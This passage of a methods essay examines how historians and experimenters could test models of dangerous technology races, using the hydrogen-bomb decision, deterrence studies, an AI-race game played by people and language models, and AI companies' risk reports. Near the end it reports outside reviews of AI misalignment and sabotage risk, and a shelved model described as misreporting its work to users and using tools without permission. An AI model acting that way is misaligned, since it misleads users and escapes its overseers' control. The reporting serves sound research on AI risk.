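The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but made their opposition conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and they thought existing methods could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

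Strauss wrote to Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. Edward Teller and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence lobbied officials and members of Congress, and Senator Brien McMahon strongly supported them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They wanted to find out whether it was feasible, but in January 1950 they did not ask for a crash programme.

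Officials' jobs did not fully determine their positions. The AEC's five commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. At the State Department, Secretary Dean Acheson came to favour it, while his adviser George Kennan opposed it. Strauss, a civilian, wanted to move faster than the generals.

It is more useful to ask what the two camps disagreed about. Suppose that both countries would gain G if neither built the weapon, compared with a world in which both did, and that the United States would lose L if only the Soviet Union had it. If q is the chance that the Soviet Union would match American restraint, restraint is the better choice when

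q > L / (L + G).

The majority of Oppenheimer's committee thought that the loss to the United States if it held back and the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb (L) was small, because atomic bombs were already powerful enough. If L is a tenth of the gain from both countries holding back (G), restraint makes sense whenever the probability that the Soviet Union would also hold back (q) is above 9%. Someone who thought L was nine times G would need q to be above 90% to favor restraint. Two advisers who agreed that q was 30% could therefore give opposite advice because they disagreed about L.

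In a race model, this is partly a disagreement about decisiveness. A modeller would have to choose whose belief to use, as with the risk at Trinity.

### Deciding without choosing

Truman asked Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. They gave him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Truman then announced that he had told the AEC to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He also ordered a review of the country's aims in peace and war.

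Schilling's *The H-Bomb Decision* (1961) describes Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb in its subtitle as "how to decide without actually choosing". In Schilling's reading, Truman took the smallest step that would settle the immediate dispute while closing off as few options as possible. He ordered work on whether the bomb was feasible but did not commit the country to producing it. Supporters got permission to proceed, and Lilienthal, who had wanted a policy review before the decision, got one that ran alongside the work.

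A single rational decision-maker might have made the same choice, even though it looks like the result of bargaining. If nobody knows whether a weapon will work, it makes sense to pay for research and decide about production later. Bendor and Hammond criticize Allison's Model I for leaving out time and uncertainty. A unitary model that includes both can also predict a limited first step.

Truman's next decision helps to separate the two explanations. On 10 March 1950, he approved preparations to produce the weapon. Someone waiting only for the research would have waited longer, because nobody had yet found a workable design, and calculations that spring made Teller's existing one look worse. The news about the rival, however, had changed. British police had arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a physicist, had worked at Los Alamos and attended discussions of the hydrogen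 bomb. After the arrest, the Defense Department asked for an all-out effort. The sequence fits a race model, in which a leader hurries when it believes its rival is catching up. It also fits a bargaining model in which the arrest strengthened the military's bargaining position.

Records of the January meeting differ on why Truman gave the first order. Gordon Arneson, an aide to Acheson, later wrote that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said they could, replied that there was no choice. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Truman said there had been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere that he had no real alternative. Arneson's version supports the unitary race model, and Lilienthal's supports a model in which officials with allies in Congress can force a president's decision.

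Lilienthal wrote his version at the time, while Arneson published his in 1969. But Lilienthal had just lost the argument, and he may have found it easier to blame Congress than to accept that Truman disagreed with him. In another diary, the White House press aide Eben Ayers recorded Truman telling his staff a few days later that the country needed the bomb, if only for bargaining with the Russians. This gives some independent support to Arneson's version, though Truman may well have had both reasons.

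Even if Congress's influence was decisive, its members were alarmed because of the Soviet test. Without that test, Strauss and McMahon would have had a much weaker case. Internal politics in this episode mostly passed the pressure of the race on to the president.

Later events suggest that some of the dispute was about facts rather than goals. In early 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design. When the advisory committee's members and other experts met that June, they supported developing it, and Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet". A better chance of success would not have changed the mind of someone who opposed the weapon only on moral grounds. But the Korean War and the president's earlier policy decision may also have influenced them.

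### Whether restraint would have been matched

Soviet sources that appeared after the Cold War show that the Soviet Union began working toward a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision about one. Spies had reported the American ideas, and Soviet physicists proposed work on a hydrogen bomb in 1946. In 1948 the government set up a group under Igor Tamm, and by the end of that year one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, had thought of a design that later worked.

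On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered the development of specific hydrogen bombs. The timing suggests that Truman's order made the Soviet programme more urgent, but the research behind the decree was older, and the decree itself may already have been planned for months. Drafts of the decree from before 31 January would help settle this.

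Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. This is the most direct Soviet testimony on the question, and it suggests a low value of q. But Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950, took no part in Stalin's decisions, and wrote decades later.

The United States never made the Fermi–Rabi proposal to the Soviet Union, so no Soviet document can show how Stalin would have answered it. The proposal depended less on trust than a simple promise would have, because other countries could detect a large test. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast detection would have reduced what a country could gain by cheating. But the Soviet Union could still have continued research up to the point of testing.

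Even if we knew what the Soviet Union intended, we could not say who was right in 1949, because the value of restraint also depended on L. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because it could have caught up in time even if it had started after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear design. That test, in August 1953, had a yield of about 400 kilotons, less than the 500 kilotons of a fission-only bomb the United States had tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb in the megaton range until November 1955.

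York knew these results, but Truman had to allow for the chance that a Soviet bomb would come sooner. Soviet scientists may have worked faster because they knew the Americans were working on the same weapon. If so, American restraint might have delayed the Soviet bomb even if Stalin had refused to hold back too.

### When internal politics changes the prediction

Under Lorentzen and colleagues' rule, internal politics counts against a race model only if including it changes the model's conclusions. In these two episodes, that depends on how officials' private interests compared with the stakes of the race, and on who controlled information about the rival.

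Private interests matter most when the gains and losses from racing are nearly equal. If the country would gain 10 by continuing and lose 9, it should continue, and so would an official who would personally lose 2 by stopping. If the gain falls to 8, the country should stop, but the official would still continue. The American project in 1945 was probably closer to the first case, at least as those who ran it saw it. The second case is more likely in a long peacetime programme with its own budget, factories and supporters in government.

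Control of information can matter even when the race is not close. If a project's managers hide from their staff that a rival has given up, the staff will behave as if the race were still on. A historian who has only the leaders' papers would then see that the government knew the rival had quit and that the laboratory did not respond. To find out why, the historian would need to know who saw each report and when.

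Truman's choice in January 1950 is harder to classify. His scientific advisers had unanimously opposed a crash programme and most of the AEC had opposed the weapon, so a government that followed its experts would have held back. Truman had the authority to overrule them and did. If the Soviet threat persuaded him, a unitary race model explains the decision reasonably well, and the dispute among his advisers adds detail. If he preferred the quiet review that Lilienthal wanted but gave way to Congress, internal politics changed at least the timing.

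Neither episode tests the prediction about safety very well, because the surviving arguments are mainly about whether to build a weapon and how fast, not about which precautions to give up. Minutes from the laboratories' safety committees would be better evidence about precautions than anything said in the seven-minute meeting with Truman.

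## Comparing a handful of races

Testing a directional prediction requires comparisons across races or dates, however good the records of one decision are. But perhaps only five to ten races had the serious rivals, large prize and shared danger that the models assume.

### What five cases can show

Suppose a historian studies five races and finds that precautions fell in all of them as enmity rose. If enmity had no effect and precautions were equally likely to rise or fall in each race, all five would match the prediction one time in 32, or about 3%. A single exception would make this evidence much weaker, since at least four of the five would match by chance 19% of the time.

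A test strict enough to exclude luck would also reject many correct models. Precautions also depend on factors outside the model, so a correct model's prediction might hold in only 80% of races. It would then hold in all five races only about a third of the time.

| Races studied | Races that must agree | Chance if the prediction is worthless | Chance if it holds in 80% of races |
|---|---|---|---|
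| 5 | All 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 5 | At least 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 8 | At least 7 | 4% | 50% |
| 10 | At least 9 | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | At least 8 | 5% | 68% |

These figures hold only if the races are independent, but four of the five that a modeller might list, all except the first atomic bomb, were mainly American–Soviet contests. If one shared cause, such as the two governments' habits of secrecy, determined the result in all four, the five races provide only two independent cases. A prediction no better than a coin toss would match both one time in four.

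Agreement with the outcomes is even weaker evidence for a model when the model is flexible. A modeller who chooses four parameters after seeing the outcomes, say enmity, the lead, decisiveness and the harm a disaster would do, may be able to match four races whatever happened in them, just as a curve with four adjustable numbers can pass through almost any four points. Only the fifth race then tests the model, and if that race had two possible outcomes, a false model would pass half the time. If the modeller can also choose a different enmity for every race, the races can't test the model at all unless separate evidence fixes the values in advance.

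The choice of races also matters. A prediction that is no better than a coin flip will match at least five of seven candidate races 23% of the time, and a modeller who writes about only five of the matches will seem to have a perfect record.

Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, describes a standard objection to small samples, that researchers cannot tell which cause mattered when a study has more possible causes than cases. The psychologist Donald Campbell made this objection in the 1960s but withdrew it in 1975. He had come to think that a good theory implies many different things about a single case, so one case can provide many checks. Process tracing uses these checks instead of counting cases.

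Levy also points out that two cases alike in every respect but one are hard to find. Comparing one country at two dates is often easier, because its institutions and history change slowly. A historian who compares American weapons laboratories in 1948 and 1950 holds constant many things that would differ between the United States and Nazi Germany. Because the American–Soviet races resemble one another, they are easier to match as cases but provide poor independent evidence.

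Some predictions can be tested with fewer cases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint cannot last if the hazard rate is below a certain cutoff. One well-documented race with a hazard rate below the cutoff and lasting restraint would count heavily against the model. A historian looking for such a case could reasonably study only episodes in which restraint lasted, although choosing cases by their outcome is a mistake when testing most other predictions.

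### Technologies that nobody raced to build

The mistake is easiest to see in research on economic growth. Analysts trying to explain fast growth in developing countries usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers and unions, so many analysts concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, scored labour repression from 1 to 4 in a much larger group of developing countries and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia alone, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. The analysts had not looked at slow-growing countries, which repressed labour just as often as fast-growing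 ones.

Choosing cases by their outcome can also hide a real cause. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate this with invented data in which a one-point rise in the cause goes with a 0.77-point rise in the outcome. When they keep only the cases with high outcomes, the figure drops to 0.18. A case with a weak cause enters this smaller sample only if something else raised its outcome, so the cause looks less important than it is.

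The same would happen to a researcher who studied only races with serious accidents. A race between mild rivals would be in the sample only if something else, such as poor management, had made it dangerous. The researcher would then underestimate the effect of enmity, and might also conclude that poor management is the main danger in all races, because that is what the detailed histories would describe.

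Levy reports that many researchers think process tracing avoids this problem, since it does not rely on comparing cases. Collier and Mahoney counter that studying the selected cases more closely cannot make them representative. The disagreement is partly about what the researcher wants to know. Process tracing can explain one laboratory's choice even if a historian picked that laboratory because it had an accident, but it cannot show how strongly enmity affects precautions in general.

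Lists of races are selected by outcome, because they leave out technologies that governments considered and dropped. Suppose that bitter enemies considered 30 dangerous technologies and raced to build 6 of them, while milder rivals considered 10 and raced to build 2. Both groups raced to build 20% of the technologies they considered, but bitter enemies would account for 75% of the races, so a list of races alone might suggest that enmity causes racing. To see that the rates were equal, a historian would need to know about the 32 technologies that led to no race.

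Some of these cases would be hard to recover even with open archives. Geddes illustrates survivorship bias with a sixteenth-century military innovation. If every state that failed to adopt it was conquered, all the states that existed in the eighteenth century would have it, and even a random sample of them could not show that it had mattered. Governments that gave up a dangerous technology usually survived, but a proposal that never got past a committee may have left only a few pages in a file that nobody has had a reason to open.

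A historian who looks for dropped technologies also has to decide which ones count. Abandoning a weapon that could never have worked, or that no rival wanted, is little evidence of restraint. The useful cases are technologies that at least two rivals thought feasible and valuable. Germany's 1942 decision against a full bomb programme might qualify, although German leaders thought a bomb would come too late for the war.

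### Thirty-four successes or two

Political scientists faced both problems, small numbers and selection, when they tried to count how often military threats work. Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, collected 54 crises from 1900 to 1980. In each, a challenger threatened a weaker state, and a defender threatened to fight on that state's behalf. They found that the defender's threats worked better when the defender had close economic and political ties with the weaker state and a local military advantage. Alliances made no systematic difference. The challenger backed down in 34 (59%) of the 58 crises since 1885 on a revised list. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, analysed these 58 crises and concluded that threats worked better if the defender could deny the challenger a quick victory.

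Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed most of the same crises and got a very different result, accepting only ten as genuine cases of this kind of deterrence and at most two of those as successes. One was an American threat that stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus, and the other was Egypt's attempt to protect Syria from an Israeli attack in May 1967. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, reports Huth and Russett's reply that the Cyprus case did not fit their definition either, since the Americans had threatened to cut off economic aid rather than to fight.

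Both teams defined deterrence the same way, but they disagreed about how to tell whether a state had intended to fight. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour, such as public statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted stronger historical evidence of intent, and they excluded Iraq's 1961 threat to Kuwait, for instance, as probably a bluff. Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules that someone could apply without knowing how each crisis ended. In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett complained that scholars had no agreed way to test ideas about deterrence.

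Scholars also disagreed about the outcomes. Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while George and Smoke counted it as a failure. The later data set in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which covers 1895 to 1985, adds compromise as a third outcome. Historians of technology races would have similar trouble deciding whether a laboratory had cut safety if it shortened a trial but added an inspector.

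### Fearon's explanation

Fearon argues that the two counts disagree mainly because both teams overlooked how crises begin. Before making a threat, a challenger considers how likely the defender is to fight. If the defender seems likely to fight, only a very determined challenger starts a crisis, and because it has already allowed for resistance, a threat from the defender is unlikely to stop it. If the defender seems unlikely to fight, a challenger may start a crisis hoping for an easy gain, then back down when the defender unexpectedly responds.

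Credible threats therefore fail more often than weak ones among the crises that occur, even though credibility prevents many crises from starting. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the same factor affects both whether an episode enters the sample and how it turns out. Lebow and Stein had removed the cases in which either side's threats were not credible, so the remaining challengers were mostly determined ones. Fearon's theory predicts that deterrence would rarely succeed in such a sample, as Lebow and Stein found.

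Two German decisions illustrate the argument. In 1902–03, Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, after American diplomats indicated that the United States would not object. When President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration, although it is doubtful that he would have gone to war. In July 1914, the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, but he supported Austria anyway. Russia's military preparations were a much more credible threat than Roosevelt's fleet, but they did not stop the war.

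In the earlier *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, Fearon (1994) tested the idea on Huth and Russett's 58 crises. If a visible indicator of commitment, such as an alliance, makes a defender more likely to fight, selection should make the defender's threats less likely to succeed once a crisis has begun. The two correlations in each row below should therefore have opposite signs.

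| Link between the defender and the state it protects | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 crises in which its threat failed) | Correlation with its threat succeeding (all 58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographical closeness | +0.44 | −0.17 |
| Arms supplies | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| Trade | +0.45 | +0.02 |

Three of the four signs reverse, and trade is the exception. This alone is weak evidence, since four fair coin flips give at least three heads 31% of the time. When Fearon controlled for other influences, alliances had a clearer negative effect, more than twice its standard error. He offered the selection argument to explain data that others had already analysed, so a new set of crises would test it better.

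In the post-1945 crises studied, defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15, compared with 2 of 9 for those without. Fearon thinks this is because challengers avoided the vital interests of nuclear states and tested them only on distant or minor issues, where any firm response was likely to work. He thinks a nuclear threat might have frightened the challenger into backing down in at most two cases.

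### When only some states enter a race

Selection can reverse the apparent effect of hostility on safety in the same way. Suppose states differ in how hostile they are to their rivals and how dangerous they think a technology is. Hostile states enter the race even if they are worried, while less hostile states enter only if they are confident that the technology is safe. Suppose also that hostility lowers any state's precautions by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and worry raises them by 0.4.

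| Type of state | Precautions if it races | Enters the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile and worried | 0.8 | Yes |
| Hostile and confident | 0.4 | Yes |
| Mild and worried | 0.9 | No |
| Mild and confident | 0.5 | Yes |

Suppose the types are equally common. If all the states raced, the average level of care would be 0.6 for hostile states and 0.7 for mild ones. But the worried mild states stay out, so the average for the mild states that race is only 0.5. A historian who compared the states that raced would conclude that hostility makes states more careful, although it makes each one less careful.

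In this example, if worry has more than twice the effect of hostility, the comparison makes hostility look helpful when it is harmful. If worry has a smaller effect than that, the comparison correctly shows that hostility is harmful but understates the harm. Adding more races of the same kind would not help, because the worried mild states would still be missing.

It would help to know how dangerous each government thought the technology was. Among confident states, the hostile ones choose 0.4 and the mild ones 0.5, which is the correct difference. But the historian would need evidence of what each government believed in every race, and even for the Trinity test, the best-documented case, that evidence is patchy and contradictory.

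Limiting the conclusion to the races that took place is a common defence, but it does not correct the estimate. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, explains that if the decision to enter is related to the outcome, the estimate is wrong even for the cases in the sample. In the example above, hostility also lowers precautions by 0.1 among the states that raced, so the historian is wrong about them too.

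Signorino thinks statistics can still be useful despite selection. The size of the error depends on how closely the decision to enter is related to the outcome, and researchers can include that decision in their analysis. Signorino and Tarar (2006) did this for deterrence by fitting their theoretical model of a crisis directly to the data. This approach needs far more than five cases, and for technology races it would also need records of the states that stayed out.

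### Larger datasets on rivalry

Researchers have assembled much larger samples for some related questions. In his 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation*, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had treated each pair of warring states as a separate case, so a single world war supplied several of his examples. Paul Diehl combined such pairs and measured military build-ups differently. In 1983 he reported that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, and that about 77% of the wars did not follow one. The difference between Wallace's and Diehl's results shows how much a large sample can depend on a few events. States may build up their forces because they already expect a war, so even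 a strong correlation would not show that arms races cause wars.

Researchers have a similar dispute about whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. A compellent threat is a demand that another state change its behaviour, backed by a threat of force. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 such threats between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even after they tried to allow for selection. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same issue of the same journal (CNAS 2014), Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail.

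The two studies can both be right, because Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, while Kroenig compares nuclear states that have larger arsenals with those that have smaller ones. They also use different data. Kroenig used a long-established list of international crises, and a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva criticised Sechser's list of threats as new and untested. But *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which describes Sechser's list, points out that the established data sets do not separate demands for change from threats meant to prevent it.

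Both samples contain less evidence than their size suggests. Kroenig's 52 pairings come from far fewer crises, so many are not independent. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, the political scientist Dan Reiter notes that there have been only 19 overt nuclear threats.

Success rates can also mislead if strong states ask for more. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and half of each group's demands succeed. The success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much on average. Adding more such crises to the sample would not correct this.

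*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that neither side of this debate has dealt properly with selection. If states can avoid a confrontation, those that remain in it tend to be evenly matched in commitment and capability, so nobody can predict the winner. The paper treats surprise threats separately, because the target has had no chance to avoid the crisis. A historian could similarly distinguish states that chose to enter a technology race from states that were forced into one by a rival's sudden breakthrough.

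Economists have studied races between firms. *Racing to Invest?* (1994), by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, used internal records from ten large drug companies and found little sign that they adjusted their research spending to match their rivals', as simple racing models predict. In a 1997 study of computer disk drive makers from 1971 to 1988, Josh Lerner found that firms somewhat behind the leader were the most likely to improve their products. His result fits the idea that laggards try harder, but these firms could do so without endangering anyone else.

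The main limitation of the larger datasets is that they don't measure how much shared risk competitors accepted in order to win. A failed disk drive mostly hurts its maker, and the studies of arms races record whether states chose to fight, not whether they skipped precautions. Nuclear crises come closest to race models, because escalation could ruin both sides. But the studies of nuclear coercion record which side got its way, not how much risk each side accepted.

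### Counting decisions instead of races

Historians could get a larger sample from the races that fit the models by counting each decision within a race as an observation. For example, they could record which precautions each laboratory took before every weapons test. Forty decisions in each of five races would make 200 observations. But decisions in the same race are not independent, because the same leaders, rules and habits shape them.

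The loss of information is greatest for quantities that differ only between races. If the correlation between decisions in the same race is ρ, then m decisions from that race are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.2, this is about 4.5, so the 200 decisions are worth about 23. However many more decisions a historian adds, each race can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or five. This applies, for instance, to the prediction that more competitors mean less safety if the number of competitors stays the same throughout each race.

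Quantities that change during a race are easier to study, because a historian can compare decisions before and after the change while the leaders and rules stay much the same. The American missile estimate of September 1961 is one possible turning point. Counting safety violations at American bomber and missile bases in the year before and the year after would test the prediction about leads better than adding a sixth race.

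## What experiments and the present AI race add to history

Experimenters can set the prize, the danger and what each side knows, and then record every choice. A historian cannot change the gap between two rivals, but can look for a date on which it changed. The competition between AI companies offers another kind of evidence, because the companies publish their views of the danger while they are still competing.

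### A race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival.

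The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, or either player in a tie, could then lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

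Even in the 90% version, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points, while one who chooses Unsafe once averages about 99 points, with a 10% risk of losing everything and otherwise winning the whole prize. As in Armstrong's model, a small cut in safety is enough to win.

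Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they raced. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions.

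In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. But they ran the three versions at different times, and 69% of the people analysed in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other personal traits.

The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

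The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. In the preregistered type of regression, neither race position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last choice (p = 0.057) was significant at the 5% level.

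The design may have hidden a real tendency for laggards to gamble. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders were disproportionately people who liked that option. Giving one player in each pair a random head start would remove this problem and test the tendency directly. The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people take risks.

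### Older contests and the missing shared danger

In the simplest laboratory contests, two people buy lottery tickets for a prize of, for example, £10. In equilibrium, each spends £2.50. The main result of such experiments is that people spend more on average than the equilibrium amount. One possible reason is that they enjoy winning. If winning itself were worth another £4 to each player, equilibrium spending would rise to £3.50 each.

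Competitors who enjoy winning would also cut safety further than a race model predicts from the material prize alone. The model would then be wrong about the level of safety, but it could still be right about what makes safety rise or fall. Some experiments are more relevant to those predictions. Fernández Domingos and Han, reviewing earlier work, report that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-takes-all or when they are unlikely to win. The first pattern fits the prediction that decisive races are more dangerous, and the second fits the prediction that laggards take more risks. They warn that the effects vary with the contest's rules and with whether people won or lost before.

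The AI-race game leaves out the shared risk that distinguishes race models from ordinary contests. A winner's setback leaves the loser no worse off, so nobody has to worry about a rival's recklessness. The loser also gets no share of the prize, which makes enmity close to 1 for every pair. An experimenter could fix both problems by letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings and by varying the consolation prize.

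The small stakes are harder to fix. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most another £5. Someone who gambles with £2 might be much more careful when a company or a city is at stake, or might be more desperate to win if losing meant ruin.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, play the same two-player game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with the 340 human records. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, while the models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

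People and models played differently even where their averages were similar. A computer program that grouped the records by their sequence of moves found eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. However, the comparison is biased toward finding more variety among people, because 60 records from one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 different people. Five of the seven models were also small or fast versions rather than their makers' most capable ones.

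Theory did worse than the average model. Fernández Domingos and Han built a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through a population. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, its main setting predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60%, and only 2% at 90%. People barely changed their behaviour between these risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better match by adding a lot of random behaviour, but this pulls every prediction towards the middle, so the match is little evidence of whether people follow the strategies in the model.

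Language models are poor substitutes for human competitors in this game, because small changes to the instructions can alter their choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, a pattern that resembles a fear of falling behind. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

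A language model can also make moves in a race game without correctly predicting their effects. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Anyone who uses such models to test a theory of races would first have to check that they can predict these effects.

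### Risk assessments written before the outcome

AI companies make the choices that race models describe, with real money and possibly real catastrophe at stake. They also leave a type of record that historians of the atomic bomb lack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its views of the danger in advance, whereas the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere came only after the Trinity test. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through their own actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

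Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, again called the risk from misalignment low. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

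The review is most useful for testing race models because it records a belief about the risk, the date and the reason for it. As with Trinity, a decision to go ahead while thinking the risk is low cannot distinguish between the models. But if the risk is low only because the systems are not yet very capable, it should rise as they improve. Researchers can then watch whether Anthropic becomes more careful, and whether its caution depends on how close its rivals are.

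That moment may be near for one danger, that AI will speed up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can also examine several rivals at once, which historians of the Cold War could rarely do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. Repeated assessments could show whether companies that are behind in the race take fewer precautions.

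The published assessments are still hard to use in a model. The main claims in Anthropic's August report describe risks with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which could mean 1% to one reader and 10% to another. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute.

Texts can also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. In the revised version, OpenAI warns that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. The change log records the revision, but a researcher who wants to know what OpenAI said on the day of release needs a copy from that day.

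### Statements as moves in the race

A company that wants to release a product has a reason to call it safe, much as a laboratory director who wants money has a reason to mention a rival. Outside review helps only if the reviewers are independent. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the review was critical, so the veto did not prevent criticism in this case. But if a company blocked a review, the public might never learn that the review existed.

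Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, citing social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, and Anthropic's power to withdraw the reviewers' access. The terms of METR's reviews have since changed. For the November review, METR saw extensive non-public data, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

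Some statements are meant to change what rivals do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and promised that Anthropic would do so even if nobody else did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can depend on what each firm expects of the other, so a promise like this could make a safer outcome possible. It could also pressure competitors to accept a burden, or persuade governments that they need not act. Amodei may well have been sincere, but his statement is part of the behaviour that a race model should explain, so it is not a neutral measure of that behaviour.

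Actions that cost the company something are better evidence, although companies choose when to announce those too.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Zeff (2026) reported the company's reasons in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at long tasks, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

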